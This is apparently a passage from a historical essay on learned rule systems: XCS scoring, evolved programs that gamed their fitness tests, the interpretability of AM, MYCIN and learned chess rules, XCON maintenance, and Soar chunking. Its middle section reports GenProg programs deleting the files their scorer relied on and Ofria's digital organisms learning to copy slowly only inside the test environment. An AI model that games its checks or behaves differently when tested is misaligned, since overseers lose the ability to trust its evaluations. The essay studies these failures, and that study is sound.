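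Kovacs concluded in 2000 that scoring by accuracy appeared to have several significant advantages over scoring by strength. He later confirmed that strong overgenerals thrive in a version of XCS altered to use strength, but not in XCS itself. Because the rules have the same form in both systems, this is good evidence that the scoring was responsible. XCS also removed Holland's message list, which the heating parasite had relied on. Without the list, however, rules could no longer leave messages for each other as a form of memory.

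Pier Luca Lanzi pointed out that fitness in XCS depends on *relative* accuracy, so a rule with no competitors gets a high score however inaccurate it is. Suppose that XCS has not yet produced the rule that predicts 0 for turning left at B, so only the overgeneral rule recommends that move there. Its accuracy is a billionth, but so is the total for its group, which makes its relative accuracy 1. XCS expects 500 from turning left and 300 from turning right, so it makes the same mistake as Holland's system. The overgeneral rule can also reproduce, which Lanzi noted may reduce performance. The fault should disappear once XCS has tried turning left at B often enough and has bred a specific rule for it.

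The other weakness can last even when the competing rules are present. Kovacs (2004) produced fit overgeneral rules in XCS by making rewards vary more in some situations than in others. Suppose an action always earns 500 in situation C, but in D it earns either 0 or 800 at random. A rule for D alone predicts the correct average, 400, and is wrong by 400 every time. A rule that covers both situations predicts 450. It is wrong by 50 in C and by 350 or 450 in D, so its average error is only 225. In D, XCS gives more credit to the general rule than to the correct one, because the small errors in C make the general rule look more accurate. If another action in D reliably earned 420, XCS would wrongly prefer the first action.

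Kovacs analysed a very simplified classifier system, so the results show when these rules can exist but not how often they occur in practice. They also show that changing the evaluator from strength to accuracy moved the weakness to different tasks. Scoring rules by accuracy also doesn't help when the reward itself is wrong. If a designer accidentally rewards a useless behaviour, XCS will give its highest score to a rule that correctly predicts that reward.

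### Evolved programs that passed the tests

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known collection of cases in which programs gamed their scoring, and the main problem in it is mistaken rewards. It gathers stories from researchers who breed programs, robot designs or simulated creatures in a computer. Most of these researchers write a fitness function, which scores each candidate, and let the best scorers produce altered copies of themselves. The genetic algorithm in a classifier system uses the same basic process on single rules instead of whole programs or designs.

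The cases closest to EURISKO involve GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving the code. A user supplies a set of tests, and candidate repairs that pass more tests have more offspring. GenProg often succeeds, but when MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, it produced a version that always returned an empty list. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and an empty list has no numbers out of order. A test that also checked whether the output contained the same numbers as the input would have rejected the empty list.

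In other experiments, GenProg scored programs on how closely their output matched the ideal output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. One program had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare, so other programs got perfect scores too. When researchers looked at the high scorers, they could see that the programs were still broken. But most of these programs hadn't deleted the files themselves, so nobody could have explained their scores by reading their code alone.

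This is the nearest match to H59. In both cases, explicit code interfered with information the evaluator relied on without changing the evaluator's own code. GenProg also produced programs that slept forever, because the researchers had limited each program's processor time and a sleeping program uses none. In all these cases, updating the fitness function or forbidding certain actions eventually produced properly repaired programs.

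Charles Ofria had more trouble with his digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for space. He wanted to study how they cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test but copied quickly outside it.

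Ofria changed the test inputs to match the random ones in the normal environment, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test as a slow copier, and afterwards half of its copies would gain the extra speed. Ofria solved the problem only when he stopped relying on a separate test and instead tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment, removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

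Several other cases in the collection follow a similar course, though the evolved designs take many different forms.

| Goal | What the score rewarded | What evolved | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that walk (Karl Sims) | Average speed over the ground | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over | Sims let the creatures settle before measuring |
| Simulated creatures that jump (Peter Krcah) | Greatest height of the centre of gravity | Tall towers that did not move | Krcah measured the height of the lowest block instead, and creatures with long poles somersaulted without jumping |
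| Networks that learn which food is poisonous (Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues) | Eating food and avoiding poison | Networks that ignored the food and alternated between eating and not eating, because food and poison came in turn | The researchers randomised the order |
| Low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms (William Punch and physicists) | Low energy in the physicists' model | All the atoms at a single point | The physicists fixed the model, the next results broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration |

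The food-tasting networks stored what they learned as numerical weights, whereas GenProg produced ordinary program code. Gaming happened with both, which supports the view that it depends mainly on the evaluator. The tasks and scoring were completely different, so the two cases are not a fair comparison of how often each form of knowledge leads to gaming.

People tend to discover gaming when an implausibly good score gives them a reason to look, as happened with H59 and in two cases from the collection. Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and expected it to take many generations. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspicious. He traced the scores to a fault in the simulator. A large enough force produced a number too big for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator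 recorded no stress on the aircraft. Krcah noticed jumps nearly ten times better than before, then watched the creatures and saw that they were not jumping.

### Why these cases give no rate

Lehman and colleagues asked mailing lists on digital evolution for anecdotes. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they called a "greatest hits" collection, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone who contributed to a selected submission became a co-author. The stories are first-hand and fact-checked, so they are good evidence that the events they describe happened.

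The 32 stories cannot be used to estimate how often gaming happens, because nobody counted the experiments in which the fitness function worked as intended. The organisers asked for surprises and then picked the best ones. Not all of the stories are cases of gaming, since some describe evolved solutions that were better than the researchers had thought possible or that resembled something in nature. The collection also understates gaming in one way, because researchers could not report cases they had missed.

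Lehman and colleagues, who have long experience with surprises in digital evolution, judge that the most common cause is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. Their judgment compares kinds of surprise and doesn't estimate what proportion of runs produce any. Estimating that would require choosing a set of experiments before knowing their results, then checking the high scorers in every one, including those whose scores looked ordinary.

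## Whether people could understand the rules

Lenat had designed the program and could read all of its code, but he could explain H59's high score only after watching the rule run. His earlier program, AM, is a better test of how much people can learn from reading the rules alone, because Lenat published its heuristics in English and other researchers tried to work out from them how the program operated.

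### AM on paper and in code

Lenat (1976) started AM with 115 simple mathematical concepts, such as sets and equality. As in EURISKO, each concept has slots and an agenda supplies the tasks. Most slots start blank, and AM works by filling them in, which sometimes leads to a new concept.

One of AM's heuristics is that if AM has looked for examples and ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a weaker version of the test might be more interesting. AM found very few examples of equality, so it weakened the definition. Under the original definition, two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and their remainders are equal. AM removed the condition about first items, which made the definition true of any two lists of the same length. This was AM's first step towards numbers.

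The heuristic and its result are both easy to follow in this form. But Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected in *AM*, a critique in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, that the techniques behind the program's impressive performance were "somewhat obscure". Lenat saw their criticism before it appeared and accepted most of the details. The thesis listed 243 heuristics as separate rules, but the code had about 150, some very big. For instance, three heuristics for finding examples of a concept might share one block of code, so anyone removing just one would have had to take that block apart.

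Other rules were in a different place from the one given in the thesis. The heuristics for suggesting new tasks were in a single list, and AM ran all of them whenever the best task on the agenda had too low a priority. Some conditions referred to what had happened "after trying to" do something else. A reader could understand these only by knowing that AM ran the relevant rules in order, then ran them all again, and kept a detailed record as it went.

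Lenat replied that Ritchie and Hanna had guessed the right answer in each of these cases, so the thesis could not have been too careless. He also insisted that AM's control structure worked as he had reported, but said he had not described the rules in enough detail. This defence weakens the case that people can understand a program through its rules, because the rules were the part that readers were supposed to be able to follow.

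According to Lenat, much of AM's power came from its ability to write and test tiny Lisp programs. The English versions of its heuristics mostly leave this out. For example, the heuristic about weakening a test does not specify which condition to remove, and removing a different condition from the definition of equality would not have led to the idea of length.

### Why AM worked

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which followed Ritchie and Hanna's paper in the same volume, Lenat and John Seely Brown reported that teaching a program to discover heuristics had been much harder than they expected. The attempt had made it clearer to them why AM had succeeded. They gave a crucial role to the way a program represents its concepts, and asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts it discovers.

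Dietterich (1987) pointed out in *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, that Lenat had explained AM in three different ways. In the thesis, Lenat credited AM's success to its heuristics and thought it had stalled because it could not produce new ones. With Brown, he credited the close match between mathematics and Lisp, which lets a small change to a short program turn one interesting concept into another. In 1987, with Edward Feigenbaum, he decided that the real limit on AM and EURISKO was their lack of everyday knowledge about the world. Dietterich complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of these explanations, so more than ten years later researchers still did not know why AM worked.

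Dietterich suspected that AM's methods of combining concepts produced so many interesting results that the heuristics hardly mattered. A program that tried every combination would take longer, but the extra time would grow polynomially rather than exponentially, so the search might still be practical. He cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, who had applied a set of such methods by brute force. Shen's program rediscovered addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square roots, exponentiation and logarithms without changing the internal form of the concepts it started with.

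Shen's results cover only some of AM's concepts, and Dietterich was still testing his hypothesis. But Lenat's thesis experiments fit that hypothesis. He found that AM kept working under many kinds of "de-tuning", as one would expect if the exact heuristics were not very important, and that a few concepts, such as equality, had a huge effect.

People could therefore read AM's heuristics one at a time and still disagree about whether the heuristics were responsible for its success. This disagreement also matters for control, not just science, because someone who believed the thesis would have tried to improve AM by giving it better heuristics, which would have made little difference if Dietterich was right.

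### The heuristic that worked only once

Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, rebuilt parts of AM and EURISKO in a program called CYRANO. He was able to write its first version almost directly from Lenat's descriptions, which counts in their favour, although he did not report whether his version repeated AM's discoveries. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) used the experience to explain why AM had stalled.

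Haase argued that a discovery program can keep going only if it can build new concepts from those it has produced. Some of AM's heuristics allow this. For example, if some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another, one heuristic defines a new concept for the overlap, and it can later be applied to that new concept too. Haase credited this heuristic with the discovery of prime numbers, after AM found that some numbers have just a pair of factors. Lenat's summary of the thesis attributes the discovery to a different heuristic, which looks at extreme cases, here the numbers with as few factors as possible. With these two accounts, even AM's best-known discovery had more than one plausible explanation in terms of its rules.

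Haase blamed a heuristic called CANONIZE for part of AM's failure. It takes two tests, one stricter than the other, and looks for a way to put things into a standard form, *f*, so that

same-size(*x*, *y*) if and only if equal(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)).

AM met this requirement by replacing every item in a list with the symbol T. The lists (a b c) and (p q r) both become (T T T), which shows that they are the same size. Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers", and AM then used other heuristics to define addition and multiplication for them.

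The English version of CANONIZE is not limited to the sizes of lists. It could also have grouped numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 5, for instance. But AM used it only once. Haase found that the code could detect only a handful of simple differences between lists, such as added, deleted or rearranged items. A list of identical Ts had no structure left for CANONIZE to work on, so the heuristic could not be usefully applied to its own result.

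A person who had read only the published heuristic would have expected it to keep producing new concepts. Haase could find the fault because CANONIZE was a separate part of the program with a stated purpose, and he could compare that purpose with what the code did. He also noticed that Lenat had supplied the idea of (T T T) as a symbol for every list of three items when he chose the name. Wentworth warned about this kind of gap between labels and contents.

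CYRANO's replacement for CANONIZE creates a proper concept for each group, such as the class of all lists with five items. By March 1987 the program had not progressed far enough to show whether this would prevent it from stalling, so Haase's diagnosis was still untested.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

Unlike AM's published rules, which differed from its code, MYCIN's English rules were translations of the rules it ran. William Clancey, who joined the project in January 1975, still had trouble understanding them. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay that April titled "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?" The rule prevents MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under about seven.

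The rule is clearly worded but doesn't include the reason. Tetracycline binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth, and can permanently discolour the teeth. A doctor who knows this can see that the rule should be broken if a child might die and no other drug is likely to work. A reader who has only the rule cannot tell whether the drug might stain a child's teeth or cause a fatal reaction, or how much the exact age matters. MYCIN's WHY command could not provide the reason, because it displayed rules and none of them contained it.

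Another MYCIN rule recommends carbenicillin together with a second antibiotic, an aminoglycoside, but leaves out the fact that the two drugs strengthen each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. The people who wrote the rules wanted MYCIN to reach its conclusions efficiently, and it could do that without the biology. Clancey encountered these gaps when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students.

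In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey separated the support for a rule, such as the facts about calcium and teeth, from the strategy implicit in how its author arranged it. One of MYCIN's meningitis rules checks that the patient is over 17 before checking for alcoholism, so that MYCIN doesn't ask whether a small child drinks too much. But the age limit looks like another piece of medical evidence, and if someone deleted it as irrelevant, MYCIN would start asking that question about children.

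A program that learns its own rules might be unable to record the reasons for them. For example, it could learn from prescriptions that doctors do not give tetracycline to young children, but the prescriptions would not include the reason, which is that the drug can stain developing teeth.

Even if every rule came with a reason, a reader would still have to work out which rule acts next. Davis and King found that reading the rules may not reveal this, even for a simple task. Rules affect each other only through the database, so to find by hand what could follow one of XCON's 750 rules, a person would have to compare its result with the conditions of the other 749, then do the same for each rule that might fire.

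### Chess trees that experts could not follow

Donald Michie, who had founded machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, and several colleagues studied rules that a program had learned from examples of chess endgames, where only a few pieces are left. A computer can work out the correct result for every position in a simple endgame, so researchers can tell exactly how accurate the learned rules are.

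They learned the rules with ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan that builds decision trees. ID3 starts with positions that people have described by features, such as whether a piece is under attack. It picks the feature that best separates the different results, divides the positions by that feature, and repeats the process on each group until every group has a single result. The trees were accurate, but *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that chess experts had difficulty understanding them because they were so complex.

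People had chosen the features carefully and ID3 had not invented any concepts, so the experts knew what each question in a tree meant. The size and arrangement of the tree must have caused most of the trouble, which supports Weizenbaum's worry about large programs more than Wentworth's about labels.

Michie used the term "human window" for the range of programs that people can follow. People have limited memories and calculate slowly, so these programs lie between two extremes. At one extreme, a program could play a chess endgame perfectly with almost no calculation by storing the right move for every position, but nobody could memorise the table. At the other, a short program could store only the rules of chess and search through all the possible continuations, but nobody could do the calculation. Michie wanted designers to keep their programs within this window, even where a machine would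 run faster outside it.

Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett developed a remedy that became known as structured induction. An expert first breaks the main question into smaller questions with familiar names, and ID3 then learns a small tree for each. For example, a single tree for a problem with 12 yes-or-no features can have up to 2¹², or 4,096, endings. If an expert can divide the features into four groups of three, with one smaller yes-or-no question for each group, each of the four small trees has at most 8 endings. The tree that combines their answers has at most 16, so the five trees have at most 48 in total.

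The saving depends on the expert finding a division that suits the problem. This takes a great deal of skilled work, which learning from examples was supposed to avoid. It also means that much of the result's readability comes from a person. EURISKO often wrote rules overnight, with no expert there to reorganise them as they changed.

Later researchers tried to build a complexity limit into the learning program. Ai and colleagues mention a system by Michael Bain and Stephen Muggleton that learned chess strategies as logical rules and kept each definition to seven rules, give or take two. Bain and Muggleton took the number from an estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory. The system learned optimal play only for positions at depth 0 or 1, the end of the game.

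### Testing people on learned rules

In 1988 Michie proposed a way to check whether people had understood what a program learned. Weak machine learning improves the program's own predictions. Strong learning also expresses the result in symbols that people can read. Ultra-strong learning also requires that people who are taught the result do better than they would by studying the examples themselves. The chess trees met the standard for strong learning, although experts could not follow them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that programs for scientific research should aim for ultra-strong learning.

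No one demonstrated it for thirty years. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues ran two experiments with cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who already knew some Prolog, a language for writing logical rules.

One experiment used data from 78 students to study how names and complexity affected understanding. The students saw a family tree and a set of rules for a relation such as grandparent, which the rules called only "p". They answered seven questions about which people the relation applied to and tried to name it. The rules used the words "father" and "mother" for some students and "q1" and "q2" for others. Some versions also had an extra concept, "p1", which meant "parent", although the students had to work that out. With p1, the definition of great-grandparent shrinks from eight rules to three.

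Familiar names helped, but p1 did not help in general. It raised scores only for great-grandparent, and only among students who had no familiar names and had not yet tried to name the relation. Even there, the evidence was weak (p = 0.09). This partly supports Wentworth's argument, since an invented concept made the program shorter without making it much easier to understand. However, 54 of the 78 students correctly named great-grandparent. They already knew that concept, whereas one from AM or EURISKO might be new to a reader.

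The hardest relation was "ancestor", whose definition was shorter than the long version of great-grandparent but referred to itself. A person's ancestors are their parents and their parents' ancestors. Only 32 students named the relation correctly, and they averaged 5.75 out of 7 on the questions, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Muggleton and colleagues noted that recognising the relation might have helped students answer the questions, or students who were good at answering the questions might also have been better at recognising the relation.

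The other experiment tested Michie's ultra-strong standard on 43 students. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a question about which pairs of substances in a made-up chemistry produce heat. Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, found the correct rules. Twenty-two students had to find the rules from the same test results, and only one succeeded.

The researchers left that student out and compared the other 21 before and after they saw Metagol's rules. Their average score rose from 1.76 to 5.24 out of 7, a very large improvement of about 1.7 standard deviations. Some of it may have come from practice, since these students had already taken one version of the test. Another 21 students saw the rules from the start and averaged 4.33, about 1.1 standard deviations above the unaided score. The two groups' scores with the rules did not differ significantly,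 so most of the benefit probably came from the rules.

This is good evidence that people can use a learned rule they could not have found themselves. However, the rule was very small and correct, so nobody had to notice a mistake in it, as Lenat had to with H59, or predict how hundreds of rules would interact.

### When explanations made players worse

In their 2020 paper on games, Ai and colleagues looked for harm as well as benefit. They first tested noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect on British undergraduates, German school pupils or people recruited online. Many of the adults already played well, and the children seemed overwhelmed by the information. The researchers then disguised the game as a contest for territory on three islands, with different pictures but the same winning patterns.

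A program called MIPlain learned a winning strategy as a set of logical rules, and the researchers turned the rules into text and diagrams. The main analysis covers 58 of 90 online participants, chosen because their first scores were neither very high nor very low. Half of them saw the correct answers to nine training questions, and the other half also saw explanations based on the rules. Everyone answered 15 questions before the training and 15 afterwards, about positions they could win in one, two or three moves.

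| Moves needed to win | MIPlain's strategy | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One | Make the winning move | No clear difference |
| Two | Make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none | Better results than without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Make one pair, so that your opponent's reply leaves you in a position you can win in two | Results fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

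A pair here means two of a player's pieces in a winning pattern whose third place is still empty. Ai and colleagues did not give standardised effect sizes. The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit, because a cautious threshold for three comparisons is a p-value of about 0.017, and only the harmful result falls below it. A smaller test, with only nine students in its analysis, found nothing significant.

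To explain the pattern, Ai and colleagues turned Michie's window into two limits. One concerns how many possible strategies a learner has to choose among. If a strategy has *n* rules with at most *j* conditions each, and a learner can build them from *m* patterns and *p* basic concepts, the number of possibilities is

*mⁿ* × *p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ.

In the island game, *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so each extra rule multiplies the number of possibilities by 4 × 2³, or 32. Two rules give about a thousand possibilities and four give about a million. The three-move strategy takes seven rules, which gives about 34 billion.

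The other limit is how much work a strategy takes to use. The researchers estimated this by counting the symbols a person would have to handle at each step, and predicted no benefit when using the rules takes as much work as solving the problem directly. This fits the one-move wins, where players would have made the same move without the rule.

Participants also had to describe their strategies in writing. Online participants seemed able to describe strategies of up to two rules, and students up to four. None of the 86 answers about three-move wins was a good description, with or without the explanations. Ai and colleagues used these answers to set the limit on the number of rules, then tested it on results from the same experiment, so other experiments would have to show whether the limit holds elsewhere.

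The harm matters to people who supervise a program. A person who half understands a complicated rule may do worse than someone who ignores it and looks at the position. Even a completely accurate explanation can have this effect, since MIPlain's three-move strategy was correct.

Teaching the parts in a sensible order can help people understand the rules. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) found in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* that people understood more when they learned simple concepts before complex ones. Some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller problems. Teaching in this way works like structured induction, and it also needs someone to choose the parts and their order.

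### Newer tests of readable rules

In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues tried to replace that person with language models. Hopper, a rule-learning program, learned to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the parts that might be faulty most evenly. With eight such parts, a four-four split provides one bit of information, while a one-seven split provides about 0.54 bits. Language models then translated Hopper's rules into plain English.

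The analysis covers 144 people, of whom 40 had no explanation, 62 had one from the language models, and 42 had a short one by an expert. Everyone then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The explanations made no significant difference on any of the three tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

The researchers also looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. In this group, the expert's explanation improved results on the circuits by 1.08 standard deviations over no explanation, while the language models' version did not help. They had not planned this comparison as a main test, so the finding is tentative and needs follow-up. Language models acting as judges had preferred the longer, machine-written explanations to the kind of hand-made ones that had worked in earlier studies, so a readable explanation that impresses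 a judge may teach people nothing.

People do much better with simple questions about short rules. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested learned rules for loans and online fraud, and 92% to 100% of responses were correct about how a given feature affected the prediction. People working in finance or risk most often preferred rules that give only the direction of an effect, while AI researchers strongly preferred rules that award points.

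Larger collections of rules have the same difficulty as the chess trees. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examined three modern methods that predict by adding up the effects of many rules. Each rule is readable, but rules about the same features often overlap and have opposite effects. Suppose one rule adds 3 points to a loan application if the applicant earns over 20,000, another subtracts 2 if the applicant earns over 30,000 and rents a home, and a third adds 1 if the applicant earns over 40,000. A tenant who earns 50,000 gets 2 points, while one who earns 25,000 gets 3. Someone who read only the first and third rules would wrongly conclude that a higher income always helps.

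Even small decision trees can mislead people. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) found unwanted features of this sort in rule-based models from well-known software, and discusses earlier work showing that a path through a tree can include many unnecessary conditions. Suppose a tree first checks whether a borrower has a guarantor and approves the loan if so, and otherwise approves it if the borrower's income is high. The path for a borrower with a high income and no guarantor reads "no guarantor, high income, approve". The missing guarantor did not affect the approval, because the tree would also have approved the loan with one. The reader can discover this only by checking the other branch, which may have changed since anyone last looked if the program is still learning.

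## Whether behaviour stayed predictable as rules accumulated

The learned models in these studies stayed fixed while people examined them, but most working programs keep gaining rules, and a new rule can change the effect of the old ones. XCON, whose rules people wrote by hand, shows how much trouble a large rule set can cause even without learning.

### XCON from 750 rules to 6,200

XCON had about 1,000 rules a year or so after Digital received it in 1980, and 2,500 by around 1984, according to Polit in *R1 And Beyond*. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported 6,200 rules after seven years.

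Much of this growth came from Digital's new components rather than from faults. XCON could not configure an order that included a new component until someone had added rules for it. But people were also rewriting existing rules. Soloway and colleagues reported that about half of the rules changed every year, or about 60 a week at 6,200 rules, and that XCON was becoming harder to change.

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of rules. With 750 rules there are about 281,000 pairs that might affect each other, and with 6,200 there are about 19 million, although the rules in most pairs are unrelated.

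Polit, who worked on AI at Digital, thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the engineers who first took charge of XCON had no expertise in AI, and none knew OPS4, its programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. Digital later gave new maintainers a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. XCON fell far short of McCarthy's hope that people could improve a program while knowing little about it, although its rules were orders rather than the statements he had in mind.

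XCON kept working well, and Digital relied on it every day. Users could expect it to configure most orders properly, but its maintainers found it increasingly hard to predict what an edit would do. It is difficult to say how much the rules caused this difficulty, because Digital's many earlier attempts to automate the job had failed and there was no conventional program to compare XCON with.

Digital responded by restructuring XCON using RIME, a programming method and rule language whose name stands for "R1's implicit made explicit". Developers had to state what part each rule played in solving the problem, which the old rules had often left unsaid. This directly targeted the "implicit context" that Davis and King had described ten years earlier. Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier RIME could make maintenance, but they were judging its potential, and one of them, Bachant, had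 worked on RIME. Digital kept using rules. In *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), members of its team looked back on a decade of building such systems.

### How Soar turns a solution into a rule

Soar writes its own rules by chunking. The name comes from psychology, where a chunk is a symbol that stands for a pattern of other symbols. Laird and colleagues write that psychologists had used the idea to explain how chess masters reproduce positions from memory, and that Newell and Rosenbloom had used it to model how people get faster with practice. Chunking was supposed to make Soar faster with practice too.

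One of Soar's test tasks was to find a path across a grid in which each point has four neighbours. Suppose the goal is five moves away and Soar has not yet learned which way to go.

1. Soar fires every rule whose conditions match, all at once, and repeats this until no more rules can fire. Some of these rules propose moves, and others express preferences among them.
2. A fixed procedure reads the preferences and tries to choose a move. Nothing favours any of the four, so it cannot choose. Soar calls this an impasse.
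3. Soar creates a subgoal, which is to resolve the impasse. Here it can use everything it knows, for example by trying out moves in its working memory until it finds a path.
4. The subgoal produces a preference for the first move on that path. The fixed procedure can now choose, and the subgoal ends.
5. Soar traces the preference back through its record of rule firings until it reaches facts that existed before the subgoal began. In this case they are the current point, the goal and the five connections along the path.
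6. Soar replaces the particular points with variables and stores a new rule: if a five-step path leads from the current point to the goal, prefer its first step.

This new rule is called a chunk. The next time Soar is five steps from a goal, the chunk fires and no impasse occurs. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1991) point out in *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* that the trace leaves out facts that played no part in the result, so a chunk can apply in situations Soar has never encountered. For example, the grid rule doesn't refer to any particular point, so it works anywhere on the grid.

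### Fewer steps but more time

Tambe and colleagues measured the effect of chunking on eight tasks. They counted the actions that Soar's rules carried out and timed how long Soar spent on matching, that is, checking whether the conditions of its rules held.

| Task | Chunks learned | Reduction in rule actions | Increase in match time per action | Total match time after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
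| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5 times | 6.7 times | About the same |
| 2-Queens | 3 | 5.2 times | 17 times | 3 times longer |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 times | 17 times | 1.2 times longer |
| Magic-square | 5 | 6.6 times | 25 times | 4 times longer |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10 times shorter |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2 times | 1.2 times | 5 times shorter |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5 times shorter |
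| Farmer | 14 | 11.1 times | 2.2 times | 5 times shorter |

Chunking greatly reduced the number of actions in every task. In the top four tasks, though, each action took so much longer that Soar saved no time overall or became slower. Just five new rules slowed Magic-square, while ten made Syllogisms ten times faster, so the number of rules does not explain the slowdown.

Matching is only part of what Soar does, and timings of complete runs show a smaller effect. Magic-square slowed from 13.9 seconds to 18.7, and the Eight-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, from 28.7 to 34.6. Only 2-Queens became much slower, going from 4.5 seconds to 13.5. The Grid task's time fell from 23.4 seconds to 12.7, so someone who looked only at total time would have counted it as a success.

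Only the top four of several dozen tasks in the project's history showed this fault. Expensive chunks were therefore uncommon, but also hard to foresee. Someone who had watched learning speed up Soar on 30 tasks would reasonably have expected the same on the next one.

### Counting the partial matches

To check the grid rule, Soar has to look for five-step paths. It starts at the current point and finds four connections. Each leads to a point with four connections of its own, so there are 16 ways of satisfying the first two connection conditions, 64 ways of satisfying the first three, and so on. The total number of partial matches is

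4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364.

Before learning, Soar considered four moves at each of five steps, or 20 in all. The chunk it learned replaced those five steps with a single step that took far more work.

Most of that work is useless, because the 1,024 complete paths lead to only 36 different points and Soar needs just one path to one of them. But the matching program finds every way a rule can match, and it cannot use hints about where to look. Once it starts, it runs to the end, and Soar cannot use its knowledge to interrupt it. Soar could not learn to skip a slow chunk even if it could identify one.

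A person who read the grid rule would understand it immediately but could easily miss how much matching work it requires, because it has only seven conditions. The number of conditions is a poor guide to that work, since the chunks in the eight tasks that required a lot of it averaged 23.2 conditions and those that required little averaged 18.2. The work also depends on facts that are not in the rule. In a corridor where each point connects only to the next one, the same rule would produce five partial matches instead of 1,364.

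Tambe and colleagues checked whether some chunks took so much computation only because Soar tested their conditions in a bad order. They wrote a program that found the best order for each chunk. With that order, these chunks took a half to a third as much computation, but still much more than most others. The program could take up to an hour on a single rule, so Soar could not use it while running.

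### Making expensive rules impossible to write

Tambe and colleagues preferred a guarantee that held however the rules changed and whether or not anyone was watching, so they rejected several other ways to deal with expensive chunks. A user could watch for slowdowns and remove the rules responsible, but Soar was supposed to run without a user's help. Soar could not judge for itself whether each chunk was worth keeping, because it could not examine its own rule memory. A time limit on matching would be simple, but it might cut off a rule that was controlling an important device at a critical moment.

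Making the rule language less expressive limited the computation needed to match a rule. The grid rule took so much computation because a point could have four values for its "connected" attribute. In the restricted language, each attribute can have only one value. The programmer has to give every point separate attributes for the neighbours above, below, left and right, and the chunk becomes more specific: if the goal is up, right, up, right and up from here, prefer moving up. Each condition can match only one fact, so five connections produce five partial matches. In general, the computation needed to match a rule grows at most in proportion to its number of conditions.

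The new chunk's main drawback is that it is less general, working from any starting point but only for a goal in that one direction and distance. Soar would need 36 such chunks to do everything the old one did. Even then, checking them all would take 36 × 5, or 180, partial matches. The advantage of specific rules grows with distance. For paths of ten steps, the single general rule would produce about 1.4 million partial matches and the 121 specific rules only 1,210.

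All four problem tasks ran faster after learning in the restricted language. The time for Magic-square dropped from 12.6 seconds to 2.7, and for 2-Queens from 3.6 to 0.4, with no more chunks than before. The other two tasks needed many more chunks, 86 instead of 11 for the Eight-puzzle and 142 instead of 17 for the Grid. The researchers picked extra training problems by hand so that the specific chunks would cover the same cases as the general ones.

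A run on 20 random Eight-puzzle problems is better evidence about predictability. The restricted version was faster on every problem. It needed more decisions because its chunks applied less often, but the time per decision stayed fairly steady. In the original version, the time per decision sometimes jumped as Soar learned, so the number of decisions a problem needed could not be used to predict how long it would take.

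The restriction also prevented a rule from triggering itself endlessly. In the original language, a programmer could write a rule such as "If the count has the value *y*, give it the value *y* + 1 as well." Each new value lets the rule fire again, so Soar would keep counting and never reach its next decision. With one value per attribute, no rule can fire more than once between decisions as long as Soar is working on a single goal.

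Programmers lost the convenience of storing a plain set, such as the blocks on a table, and writing one rule that matched any member of it. They had to arrange the blocks in a list and have Soar step through it. To see how much trouble this would cause, the team converted R1-Soar, a program of about 450 rules that did part of XCON's job. The conversion took two person-days instead of the week or two they had expected. R1-Soar used only four plain sets, though, and they did not expect every program to be as easy to convert.

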